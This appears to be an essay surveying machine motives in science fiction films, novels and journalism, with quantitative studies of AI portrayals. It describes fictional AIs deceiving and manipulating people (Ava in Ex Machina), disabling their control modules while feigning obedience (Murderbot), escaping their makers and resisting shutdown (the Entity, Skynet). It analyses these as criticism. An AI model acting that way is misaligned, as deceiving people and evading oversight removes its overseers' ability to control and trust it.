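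None of the four motives fits Samantha in *Her* well. She starts as a servant, becomes a partner and then outgrows the partnership. Theodore suffers because she turns to other interests, while people in "With Folded Hands" suffer because the humanoids never leave them alone. Awards Radar (2026), in a list of films and series about artificial companions, calls her "eventually unreachable" and says that this is what hurts.

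When OpenAI gave its chatbot a conversational voice in 2024, many people thought of Scarlett Johansson's performance as Samantha. The essay *Tron: Ares Wants to Gaslight You About the Future of AI* notes that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that it felt "like AI from the movies".

Ava, the imprisoned robot in *Ex Machina*, uses conversation to escape. Nathan, who founded a search engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to spend a week judging whether Ava has a mind. Ava repeatedly causes power cuts that switch off the cameras, and during one of them she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. When Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory and build a new model, he plans to get her out.

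Nathan then explains the real test. Ava's only way out was to use Caleb, whom Nathan chose because Caleb was lonely. Nathan also based her face on Caleb's pornography searches. To succeed, Ava would need imagination, empathy and skill at manipulating people, and Nathan considers using them proof of intelligence. Her deceit is therefore partly what he set her to do, although he didn't expect her to get out. The film leaves open whether she ever liked Caleb.

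### Free to revolt, or to watch television

The robots in the 1973 film *Westworld* have no stated motive for rebelling, but those in the television series (2016 to 2022) have good reason to. Guests at a theme park rape and kill the robot "hosts", and technicians repair the hosts, erase their memories and start the day again. A software update lets some hosts recall earlier lives. Dolores, who plays a rancher's daughter, remembers about thirty years of this treatment. At the end of the first season she shoots the park's co-founder, Robert Ford, and the hosts begin killing the guests.

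But Ford wrote the update and arranged the evening, because he had decided the hosts could become conscious only through suffering. Like Dr. Gall in *R.U.R.*, he made the rebels able to revolt. The hosts also use power as Čapek's robots do. By the fourth season, a copy of Dolores controls the minds of a whole city of people, and hosts visit it to amuse themselves.

Kidd (2023) argues in *Imagining Artificial Intelligence as Sentient Synthetic Anthropomorphs* that *Westworld* and the series *Humans* (2015 to 2018) moved towards sympathetic portrayals of machines. Kidd connects this with the complicated storytelling of long television series, in which characters change and viewers shift their allegiances.

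Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first Murderbot story, begins after its narrator has hacked the module that punishes it for disobeying. Most rebellion stories build up to a moment like this. The narrator is a security unit, part machine and part cloned tissue, whose owner rents it out to survey teams. It says it could have become a mass murderer, but then discovered that it could get the entertainment channels. By its own count, it has since consumed nearly 35,000 hours of films, serials, books, plays and music, while pretending to be obedient so that nobody scraps it.

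Murderbot, as it privately calls itself, protects its clients from people who want to kill them, and it comes to care about them, which it finds embarrassing. At the end, the survey's leader buys it and offers it a home on her planet, where it would have a legal guardian instead of an owner. It doesn't know what it wants, but it doesn't want anyone else to decide, so it leaves on a cargo ship. Its story is closest to cooperation, although Murderbot prefers to keep its distance from people. Apple turned the book into a television series in 2025.

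Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is narrated by a devoted servant. Klara is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered companion whom a mother buys for her sick daughter, Josie. Klara believes that the Sun is a kind being who can heal people. She asks him to save Josie and promises in return to destroy a machine that pollutes the air. To do this, she gives up some of the fluid in her own head. If Josie dies, the mother wants Klara to move into a replica of Josie's body and carry on as Josie.

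Josie recovers, grows up and leaves for college. Klara ends up in a yard for discarded machines, going over her memories and apparently content. She thinks she could never have become Josie, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. In "Helen O'Loy", the reader sees a devoted machine only through the men who enjoy her devotion. Klara's own account is just as loving, but it is much harder to read comfortably because she sees nothing wrong with how people treat her. Her motive is servile, but most readers will probably find the book tragic.

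### Films made around and after ChatGPT

*M3GAN* premiered in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, so the film was not a response to ChatGPT. Gemma, a toy designer, builds a robot doll for her orphaned niece, Cady, and tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a neighbour's dog, the neighbour, a bully and Gemma's boss. Its instruction is the humanoids' Prime Directive from "With Folded Hands", applied to one child. The doll serves Cady until near the end, when it rebels and announces that its new primary user is itself. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), Gemma rebuilds the doll to fight a military robot, and it changes sides, as the Terminator did in *Terminator 2* (1991).

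The 2023 series *Mrs. Davis* treated excessive service as comedy. The Pitch's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die has human flaws* describes it as a "gonzo odyssey" about world-dominating software, with nuns, assassins and chicken wing restaurants. The software began as an app for a chain of these restaurants and is still trying to satisfy its customers.

In *The Creator* (2023), a nuclear explosion destroys Los Angeles. The United States blames AI and sets out to destroy all of it, including the robots who live peacefully among people in Asia. One of these robots says that a human coding error caused the explosion and that the robots want only peace from the West. Endres and Frieß, in *Fiction meets fact*, point out that there is no plausible technical reason for the robots to use night-vision devices or carry their wounded on stretchers. These details make the robots look like people under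 attack. Nancy Xu, who founded an AI company, chose the film as her favourite in Fortune (2023) and complained that too many dystopian films make the public fear AI, a complaint she had a commercial interest in making.

The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) is the Entity, a cyberweapon that has escaped its makers' control. In the first film it tricks a submarine crew into destroying their own vessel, and later imitates a colleague's voice to misdirect the hero. In the second it takes over the world's nuclear weapons and plans to survive the war in a secure vault. Every government wants to own it, and the hero trusts none of them. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* calls it uninteresting because it is little more than a master plan that the heroes discuss in scene after scene.

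In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a household robot named Roz washes up on an island with no people and searches for someone who needs a task done. After she accidentally crushes a goose's nest, she raises the surviving gosling, which requires her to go beyond her programming. When her manufacturer sends another robot to take her back, the island's animals fight for her. Roz is a ROZZUM unit, a name that recalls the factory in Čapek's play.

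In *Companion* (2025), Iris discovers that she is a robot and that her boyfriend, Josh, controls her from his phone. He has removed her safeguards and brought her to a rich man's house so that she will kill the man in self-defence and Josh can take his money. She gets hold of the phone, sets her intelligence to the maximum and eventually kills Josh. Loud and Clear Reviews' *5 Films About Artificial Intelligence Gone Wrong* concludes that people can easily manipulate an AI and use it against us, especially one that knows intimate details about its user.

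| Film | What the machine wants | Who is mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|
| *M3GAN* | To protect a child, then to keep her | The machine, after careless instructions |
| *The Creator* | Peace | The US government |
| The last two *Mission: Impossible* films | Control and survival | The machine and the governments that want it |
| *The Wild Robot* | To complete a task, then to care for her son | The manufacturer |
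| *Companion* | To please her boyfriend, then to be free of him | The boyfriend |

### Have the portrayals become more nuanced?

Many critics think machines in fiction have become kinder or more complicated. Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* makes the claim in its title. The works above give it some support, since Klara and Murderbot have more inner life than Gort, and Iris has better reasons to rebel than Skynet.

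Several recent works still show machines turning on people. In *Atlas* (2024), a Netflix action film, a robot named Harlan overwrites his programming and frees other AIs. RTÉ puts the toll of the resulting uprising at three million people. In *T.I.M.* (2023), a couple's robot manservant becomes infatuated with the wife, and his obsession ends in violence, according to Verdict. But *Atlas* also has a friendly AI, in the heroine's armoured suit. *Terminator 2* divided its machines between hero and villain in the same way more than thirty years earlier.

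The claim also combines two different changes, machines becoming friendlier and machines becoming more complicated. The voice that answers a superhero's questions in his suit is friendly but simple, while Ava is complicated and not friendly. Complicated machines also aren't new, since Čapek's rebels and Data were complicated.

One content analysis of films from 2014 to 2024 found a move from allies to villains. IMDb lists 186 features from those years with the tag "artificial intelligence". The researcher took the one IMDb ranked most popular in each year, eleven films in all, and sorted each film's AI into themes such as support, threat and ethics.

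From 2014 to 2019, the AI was a helper in five of the six films: the robots TARS and CASE in *Interstellar*, the droid K-2SO in *Rogue One*, and superheroes' assistants in the others. In the sixth, the peacekeeping program Ultron decides that peace requires the end of humanity. Three of the five films from 2020 onwards presented AI as a threat. In *Superintelligence* (2020), a program studies one ordinary woman to decide whether to save, enslave or destroy humanity. The other two were *Don't Look Up* (2021) and the 2023 *Mission: Impossible* film. The researcher connected the darker films with worries about jobs, surveillance and manipulation by algorithms.

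The sample is too small to show a trend, and the researcher warned against inferring one. One person did all the coding and checked it by repeating it a week later. *Don't Look Up* counted as a threat because of its social media algorithms, though no machine in it has a motive. Four of the five early helpers come from *Star Wars* or superhero films, where the hero's equipment usually helps him. The pattern could have disappeared if a different film had been slightly more popular in two or three of the years.

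Milette Gillow, who runs a programme for women founders, also sees a decline in sympathy, but dates it earlier. She told Kelly (2026), in *‘Are we the baddies?’*, that *Bicentennial Man* and *A.I.* portrayed machine minds positively around the turn of the century, and that in *Ex Machina* and *Her* "AI became a seductress". That describes Ava in *Ex Machina* better than Samantha in *Her*, who isn't trying to trick Theodore. Stat Significant's much larger count, based on plot summaries, showed no long-run change in how often AI is the villain.

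Whether a fictional machine rebels probably depends more on the type of story than on the year, since an action film needs an enemy and a novel narrated by a robot needs a narrator worth listening to. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, examined nine films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. Rebellion was associated with a high level of violence and with independent artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can think for itself about almost anything. Stories leaned more towards coexistence when the machine cared for people or managed something and the violence was limited. Endres and Frieß compare two household robots, Andrew in *Bicentennial Man* (1999), who wants a wife and an ordinary human life, and T.I.M., who becomes aggressive. They attribute the difference to the needs of each plot rather than to the robots' design.

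Some critics regard the kinder machines as a step backwards. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a military program develops a conscience and defects, while his deputy, Athena, will do anything to complete her directive. The *Tron: Ares* essay argues that Athena is the more fitting picture of AI, and that if a real AI went wrong, a second one would be unlikely to develop a conscience in time to stop it.

### Whose fault it is in 2026

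Two of the most popular science fiction films of 2026 are not about AI. SlashFilm's *14 Best Sci-Fi Movies Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) leads with *Project Hail Mary*, in which a man befriends an alien, and *Backrooms*, about a portal to endless yellow corridors. *Backrooms* became the studio A24's biggest hit.

The first big AI film of 2026, *Mercy*, came out in January. A detective named Raven wakes up in a chair that will kill him unless he convinces an AI judge, Maddox, within ninety minutes that he did not murder his wife. He has access to the city's surveillance records. Maddox has a great deal of power, but its motive is servile: it wants to reach the right verdict. The murderer turns out to be a man who framed Raven and wanted Maddox shut down. At the end Raven concludes that humans and AIs all make mistakes, a line that Michigan Public (2026) calls a "spectacularly unpersuasive copout".

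A review in Awards Radar (2026) calls *Mercy* pro-AI propaganda and points out that the villain could have brought down the court by publicising what he knew about it. Flickering Myth was also uneasy that the story builds to a plea for coexistence. On Rotten Tomatoes, 81% of verified ticket buyers rated the film favourably, compared with 24% of critics.

In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, from February, a man from the future bursts into a Los Angeles diner and recruits the customers to stop an AI from ending the world, as he has tried to do many times before. The recruits have already encountered milder forms of the threat. One has lost a boyfriend to virtual worlds, and another, whose son died in a school shooting, has been offered an artificial replacement. Tallerico (2026) takes the message to be that AI is "dangerously hollow", copying human experience without the mess that makes it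 human. On that reading, the machine's motive matters less than what people give up to it. In *Soulm8te*, a spin-off from *M3GAN*, a man's robot lover turns deadly after he tries to make her truly conscious. The journalist Garth Franklin (2026) reported that the film would skip cinemas and be released digitally in August.

Several critics think the villain is now the person who owns or makes the technology. Renée Shaw, who makes comic videos about founders, told Kelly that none of these films are against technology. Their message, she said, is "Unchecked power plus a God complex plus nobody saying no equals bad." Jason Druker, an investor, said that people complained about hype after the dotcom crash and now complain about power. A Criterion essay considers how ownership affects the machine. In *After Yang* (2021), a father trying to repair the family's android finds that its memories are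 locked inside proprietary software. The essay argues from this that legal and economic interests shape even our ideas of what a self is.

*Companion* fits this account very well, and *The Creator* fits it fairly well. But a story can take the blame off the machine without putting it on the owner. The hidden villain of *M3GAN 2.0* is a campaigner against AI, and in *Mercy* he is a man with a grudge against the court. Neither film is hard on the people who build the machines, which may be why some reviewers took *Mercy* for an advertisement. Blaming the makers isn't new either, since Alquist did it in *R.U.R.*

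By autumn 2026, some filmmakers had turned from fictional machines to the real people behind technology companies. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Are This Fall’s Favorite Movie Villains* lists *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, the documentary *Musk*, and *Artificial*, about Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI and his return. Amazon's studio was going to distribute *Artificial*, but withdrew days after Amazon made a $50 billion agreement with OpenAI. The film is due in cinemas on Christmas Day. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it both despairing and exhilarating.

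Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, suggests that such films could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. The first of them, *The Social Reckoning*, flopped in October, and Chitwood (2026), in *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'*, wonders whether audiences want to watch films about technology bosses.

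## What counts of films and books show

The largest count of AI in films found that it is the villain only about half the time, contrary to the common belief expressed in the title of DW's two-minute video report *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). But a villain can be anything from Skynet to a robot doll that takes its instructions too seriously, and hardly anyone who has counted fictional machines has also recorded what the machines wanted.

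### Friend or foe

Stat Significant, a data newsletter, made that count in 2025 by training a model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was humanity's friend or foe. The villains' share has stayed at roughly half for seventy years. The number of films with AI has grown, though, with one jump in the 1980s and another from the 2010s, and nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade feature it. Hostile and friendly machines have therefore both become more numerous, so someone who noticed only the villains could correctly report an increase.

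Stat Significant doesn't report checking the model against human readers, and many films don't fit the question. *Terminator 2*, for instance, has both a friend and a foe. Plot summaries probably also exaggerate the villains, because a summary has to mention a computer that kills the crew but can leave out a helpful robot in a minor role. The newsletter concludes that a fictional AI has roughly a 50% chance of being one that "will seek our annihilation", but the model didn't measure whether AIs wanted to wipe out humanity. HAL, for example, kills most of a spaceship's crew but shows no interest in the rest of humanity.

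*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) examined a much smaller set of 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. It found that films tend to emphasize either a robot's extreme social abilities or its violent and destructive motives, with the first slightly more common. Relations between people and robots are therefore mostly friendship or antagonism. One film is about 3% of the sample, so the difference may be only a film or two. A robot can also be both socially skilled and violent, like Ava in *Ex Machina*, who uses her social skill to get a man to help her escape.

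Researchers who reviewed 134 popular films for ideas about robot design counted how many robot servants and assistants stayed loyal to their owners, which is closer to a measure of motive. Of 59 such robots, 49 (83%) stayed loyal. Most of the films date from after 1980. The 83% figure covers only servants and assistants, and the other 49 of the 108 robots in the review had different roles, such as soldier. Loyal robots can also do great harm, as the false Maria does in *Metropolis* when she carries out the plans of the man who built her.

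### Ninety years of good and bad feeling

In *Untold AI*, a 2018 series of posts on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, designer Chris Noessel scored films and television series on their tone toward AI, from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The first *Terminator* film gets −2 because nothing balances its evil machines. *Transformers* gets 0 because it has both good and bad robots. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets +2 for the android Data, although he has an evil brother.

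On this scale, portrayals of AI on screen started out very negative, had high points in the 1950s, were neutral to bad from 1960 to 1980, and have been mixed since. By 2017 the average across all the works was slightly below zero. Noessel expected a negative result because AI makes an easy villain that doesn't offend any country or ideology.

Noessel's summary and text seem to disagree about the best period for positive AI because they describe different charts. In the summary, he calls the 1960s the high point, but in the text he credits *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), *Forbidden Planet* (1956) and *The Invisible Boy* (1957). One chart averages the works released in each year and peaks in the 1950s. The other averages everything released up to a given year, and it turned positive in the 1960s because of those earlier films. The yearly chart is the better one for judging when filmmakers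 portrayed machines most favorably.

Noessel doesn't say in the post how many works he scored, but the early averages depend on very few. He attributes the negative start to two films, *Metropolis* and *Der Herr der Welt*. The robots in both carry out a human villain's plans, so by motive they are servile. Robby in *Forbidden Planet* and Gort in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* are servile too. The biggest improvement in tone in Noessel's data therefore happened when the people giving the orders changed, with little change in the machines' motives.

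He also compared a viewer who had seen every release with one who had seen only those from the previous 35 years, to test how much an audience's memory matters. For about thirty years after 1973, the second viewer would have had a slightly more positive impression of AI, because they had missed *Metropolis*. This reversed in 2003, when two *Matrix* sequels and the third *Terminator* film came out. The difference was always small, and by 2017 it had almost disappeared.

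The scores are Noessel's own judgement, and he calls them arguable. At least one of his other figures must be wrong. He reports robots in roughly 84% of the works, AIs without robot bodies in 42% and both in 16%, but the first two figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% of the works must have both.

### Kinds of machine

Osawa's team in Japan did the most careful coding of individual machines. Two experts rated the traits of 115 fictional AIs on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. The analysis relied mainly on nine traits: friendliness to humans, generality (the range of things the AI can do), consciousness, acting as part of a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. The experts' agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

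Only friendliness has much to do with motive. Osawa and colleagues used software to group similar machines, and it produced four types:

| Type | Example | Number | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Atom in *Astro Boy* | 46 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | HAL 9000 | 26 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet | 25 | 0.82 |
| Machine | The Robot Mother in Maurice Hugi's "The Mechanical Mice" | 18 | 0.58 |

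The four types did not differ significantly in friendliness. The average for all 115 is about 0.73, well towards the friendly end. Skynet belongs to one of the friendlier types because, like the others in that type, it is intelligent, widely connected and hard to locate. The scheme doesn't separate rebellious machines from obedient ones, though a historian could use it to study what people thought a thinking machine would look like.

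The scheme does show one change over time, a rise in infrastructure AIs. The team's table lists none before 1946, 14 among the 74 works from 1946 to 1995, and 11 among the 29 since then, although the team's text divides the works between the periods differently. The spread of real computer networks is the obvious explanation. But these figures can't show how common such AIs are in fiction as a whole, because when several AIs were alike, the experts kept only the original.

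For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected 565 pages of IMDb synopses of 113 films. Software grouped passages with similar vocabulary, and the researchers then named the six groups. "Antagonist" was the largest, with 27% of the text the software could classify, followed by "support" with 22%, "relationship" with 17%, "production" with 14%, "rule" with 12% and "institution" with 8%.

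The percentages are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis, and the 27% figure does not mean that AI is the enemy in 27% of films. The typical words in the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", while those in the support group include "ship", "escape", "battle" and "planet". The program seems to have separated the chases in *The Terminator* from the space battles in *Star Wars*. *RoboCop*, whose hero is a cyborg policeman, is in the antagonist group. The sample also includes *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, which has no fictional AI.

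Readers can make a similar mistake with a list of themes. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* surveyed 300 works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. Uprising is one of these eight themes, which doesn't mean that an eighth of the stories are about it. A theme is listed if it keeps coming up, whether in twenty works or two hundred, and one work can contain several. Some of the 300 works aren't fiction.

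### Why fictional machines make bad decisions

The closest thing to a large count of motives came from a project on robot safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, had a language model list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list has 824 entries, including 95 scientific books. They then had the model recall the important decisions in each work. A further analysis by a language model labelled the reasons for bad decisions, using 13,058 moments from 783 works. The commonest were:

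| Reason for a bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreting instructions | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% |
| Questionable assessment of risk | 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% |

Misread instructions and conflicting goals account for 26.7% of the moments, about five times as many as self-preservation. A machine with either problem is usually trying to do its job, so if the labels are roughly right, fictional machines do harm much more often by doing their jobs badly than by trying to stay alive.

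Besides self-preservation, a machine can turn against its makers because of utilitarian calculation, which means adding up the benefits and harms for everyone. Resentment and the wish for freedom are missing from the ten most common reasons, which is odd for a genre that includes *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and *Westworld*. The analysis covers only bad decisions, so it records little about machines that cooperate.

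The model also worked from memory, without access to the books or scripts. In its output, Skynet launched its missiles to protect the future of the planet, but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. A mistake like that could misclassify the motive of one of the genre's best-known machines as utilitarian calculation instead of self-preservation. Sermanet and colleagues point out the error themselves. They argue that accuracy isn't essential for inventing difficult situations to test robots, which was their purpose, but it is essential for anyone who wants to use their figures as literary history.

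The study's most quotable figure is that fictional machines' decisions agreed with human values only 21.2% of the time. It comes from 51 questions about six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, Asimov's "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book about the risks of AI. Three people judged the possible answers, and the figure counts only those on which all three agreed. It describes a few famous disasters and cannot represent the other 818 works.

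### The works that get counted

A search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb in 2020 returned 735 results, according to SocietyByte. Most people who code films by hand look at far fewer and start with the famous ones. Cosmos' *Cinematic bias* reports that a University of Cambridge team analysed the 142 most influential AI films from a century of cinema to see who builds the machines. The team found that only 8% of the AI scientists were women. Influential films suit a study of what audiences have absorbed, but they are a poor guide to what writers have imagined, because a quiet story about a helpful robot is less likely to become influential.

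Franchises also skew the counts, because counting every sequel gives a few machines a great deal of weight. When Stat Significant ranked AI films by how often other Wikipedia articles link to them, most of the top films were science fiction from the years after *Star Wars* or recent franchise blockbusters. Oliveira and Yadollahi counted each franchise once, so *Star Wars* had no more weight than a single film.

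Most of the samples are also largely in English. The review of 134 films included almost no Japanese animation, which its researchers called a huge drawback. Osawa's sample is the main exception, with 55 Japanese works and 52 American ones. But only eight of its 115 works come from other countries, and 93 first appeared as novels and seven as films. If its machines seem friendlier than those in the film counts, the reason could be the Japanese works, the large share of novels, or the experts' preference for variety.

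Short stories receive less attention than films. Pintér's (2026) Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, describes a project by Andrew Dana Hudson and colleagues on nearly a hundred short stories. They left out films, television and novels to get past clichés such as the killer robot, and concluded that AI remains deeply ambiguous. Pintér also contrasts the findings of Osawa's team, which found many kinds of AI in fiction, with the views of experts consulted by Jennifer Chubb and colleagues, who complained of hearing little except threats and short-sighted technical fixes. He suggests that either the experts overlook the variety or the media repeat a few typical examples.

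None of these counts, and none of the studies Pintér describes, gives the shares of rebellion, servility, tragedy and cooperation by decade. Stat Significant and Noessel covered many decades but didn't record motives. Sermanet and colleagues recorded reasons but published no dates for them. Patricia Warrick's survey has the same gap, and the study of films from 2014 to 2024 was far too small. Paula Murphy's book on AI in film goes decade by decade from the 1950s, and she describes machines developing from monsters into complex characters who can love and sacrifice themselves. But her account is a critic's reading of selected films and gives no percentages.

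### Twenty works, coded twice

A small example shows how much such percentages would depend on the coding rules. The table below lists five works from each of four periods, labeled first by main motive and then by every motive that matters to the plot. All twenty are fairly well known and easy to label, so the shares illustrate the method and are not an estimate for science fiction as a whole.

| Work | Main motive | Every motive present |
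|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Rebellion | Rebellion, servility, tragedy |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | Servility | Servility |
| "Helen O'Loy" (1938) | Servility | Servility |
| Binder's "I, Robot" (1939) | Tragedy | Tragedy |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Servility | Servility |
| *Forbidden Planet* (1956) | Servility | Servility |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Cooperation | Cooperation, rebellion |
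| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Rebellion | Rebellion, tragedy |
| *2001*, the novel (1968) | Tragedy | Tragedy, rebellion |
| *Colossus*, the film (1970) | Servility | Servility, rebellion |
| *Blade Runner* (1982) | Rebellion | Rebellion, tragedy |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Rebellion | Rebellion, servility |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Servility | Servility, rebellion |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Rebellion | Rebellion |
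| *WALL-E* (2008) | Cooperation | Cooperation, servility |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Rebellion | Rebellion, tragedy |
| *All Systems Red* (2017) | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| *Klara and the Sun* (2021) | Servility | Servility, tragedy |
| *M3GAN* (2022) | Servility | Servility, rebellion |
| *Companion* (2025) | Rebellion | Rebellion, servility, tragedy |

The two columns give these shares:

| Motive | Main motive only | Every motive present |
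|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 35% | 60% |
| Servility | 40% | 60% |
| Tragedy | 10% | 40% |
| Cooperation | 15% | 15% |

The right-hand column adds up to 175% because the average work has nearly two motives. Rebellion is the main motive in about a third of these works, but three in five contain one, so either figure could be reported accurately. Tragedy gains the most when all motives are counted because it is often the reason for a revolt, as it is for Ava and the replicants, and a count of main motives records only the revolt.

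Some of the labels are debatable. The computer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* helps his friends overthrow the authorities who own him, so he is a rebel under the definition, although few readers would think of the book as a machine uprising. Another person might reasonably classify *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *Companion* as mainly tragedies, which would cut rebellion from 35% to 20% and raise tragedy from 10% to 25%. The second column would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer it.

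Even the trend over time depends on how motives are counted. If only the main motive counts, rebellion accounts for one work in five before 1951, one in five from 1951 to 1979, three in five from 1980 to 2009 and two in five since then, so it appears to peak in the period that includes *The Terminator*. If every motive counts, the figures are one, four, four and three in five, and the rise comes one period earlier.

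The choice of medium matters about as much. Rebellion is the main motive in five of the eleven films (45%) but in only two of the nine novels, stories and plays (22%). Someone who counted friends and foes instead would find more foes than rebels, because they would probably class the servile machines in *Metropolis*, "With Folded Hands", *Colossus* and *M3GAN* as foes.

With five works per period, each work shifts the result by twenty percentage points, so a proper count would need far more. If about 40% of a decade's works depicted rebellion, a random sample of roughly 90 would usually come within ten points of that share. Sampling every decade from the 1920s to the 2020s this way would take about a thousand works, chosen without regard to fame, with at least two people labeling each one.

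## Machine motives in journalism, 1920s to 2026

In the autumn of 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot had shot its inventor. In the version retold in Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*, Harry May was in Brighton, England, showing visitors Alpha, a two-ton mechanical man that could fire a pistol at a target. He put the gun in Alpha's hand and crossed the room to set up the target. Alpha stood up without an order, ignored May's shouts to sit down, and fired a bullet that shattered the bones in May's hand. Then it dropped the gun and went back to its chair. May said, "I always had a feeling that Alpha would turn on me some day."

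Almost none of this happened. The gun went off too early while May was handling it, and the powder burned his hand. Gizmodo found only one newspaper that printed this account, and it still used the headline "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented."

Reporters write about real machines, so it is sometimes possible to check whether a machine could have had the motive in a news story, whereas a novelist can give a machine any motive.

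### Exhibition robots

The robot Alpha almost certainly had no motives. When May exhibited it at Macy's in New York in 1934, its feet were bolted to the floor. Time's *Science* column still called it "a grim and gleaming monster" and noted the revolver in its fist. May had a technical explanation of how it responded to speech, but *Alpha* (2013), a page on a website about early robots, concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated it.

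Editorial writers treated the shooting as a fable. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) quotes a Louisiana paper that compared Alpha with Frankenstein's creature and wrote that "life has imitated art once more." The imitation came from the newspapers, which were retelling a familiar story. *R.U.R.* had opened in New York ten years earlier, and a film of *Frankenstein* had been a hit the previous winter.

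The Louisiana editorial may not have been a local opinion either. Slate also quotes a column by Bruce Catton, printed in an Ohio paper the next day, about how machinery has changed life for "the wage-earner, the farmer, the soldier, the merchant". The extract from the Louisiana editorial in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* contains almost the same sentence. Both papers probably printed the same syndicated column, so counting newspapers would exaggerate how many people wrote about their dread of robots.

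Slate and Gizmodo both attribute the story's success to the Depression. Nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed by 1933, and many people blamed machines. The musicians' union had already spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music in cinemas, whose advertisements showed the recordings as menacing robots. But a robot that takes someone's job is doing what its owner bought it to do. Fear of unemployment therefore better explains why readers disliked robots than why they believed one had turned on its owner. They had fiction to draw on for that belief.

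Elektro, the robot that Westinghouse showed at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, only appeared to obey spoken orders. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Elektro the Motoman Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*, the robot responded to the rhythm of the syllables. An operator could start the same trick with "Tell us how old you are" or "Count your age with fingers", as long as the pauses came in the right places.

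### Electronic brains

After the Second World War, reporters had real computers to write about, and they called them "giant brains" or "electronic brains." The names annoyed some of the people who used the machines, including the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote to *The Times* of London in 1946 to object that the machines did only what their operators instructed them to do.

A brain gives a machine ability but not motives, and much of this coverage was about ability. For example, on election night in 1952, the computer UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower from the early returns. The people running it for the broadcaster CBS didn't believe the forecast and held it back. Later that night they admitted on air that the machine had been right.

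Robots in the news were mostly weapons and spacecraft. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined *New York Times* abstracts from 1956 to 1986 and found 247 that mentioned robots and only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977. In the 1950s, the robots were mainly missiles, including "the almost human robot of the skies". In the 1960s and 1970s, they were usually in space. The first article on concerns about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s, as did the first report of a robot killing someone.

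In January 1979, the arm of a one-ton robot hit Robert Williams in the head and killed him while he was fetching a part from a storage bin. He was a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts that his family sued the manufacturer, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanism, not even a warning noise, and that a jury awarded them $10 million. A burned hand had been reported as a rebellion in 1932, but by the 1980s a court could treat a death caused by a robot as an industrial accident.

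### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz's main study covers more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated its relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was that humans would lose control of powerful AI, which the researchers illustrated with examples from films, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios".

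Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and the number of both kinds of article grew. An article counted as optimistic if its average score was above the midpoint, so many of these articles may have been only mildly hopeful. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether an article was above or below the midpoint.

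The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Concern about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew, while complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked to AI after 2010. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, so the later rise in fear of losing control doesn't seem to have come from more articles about films.

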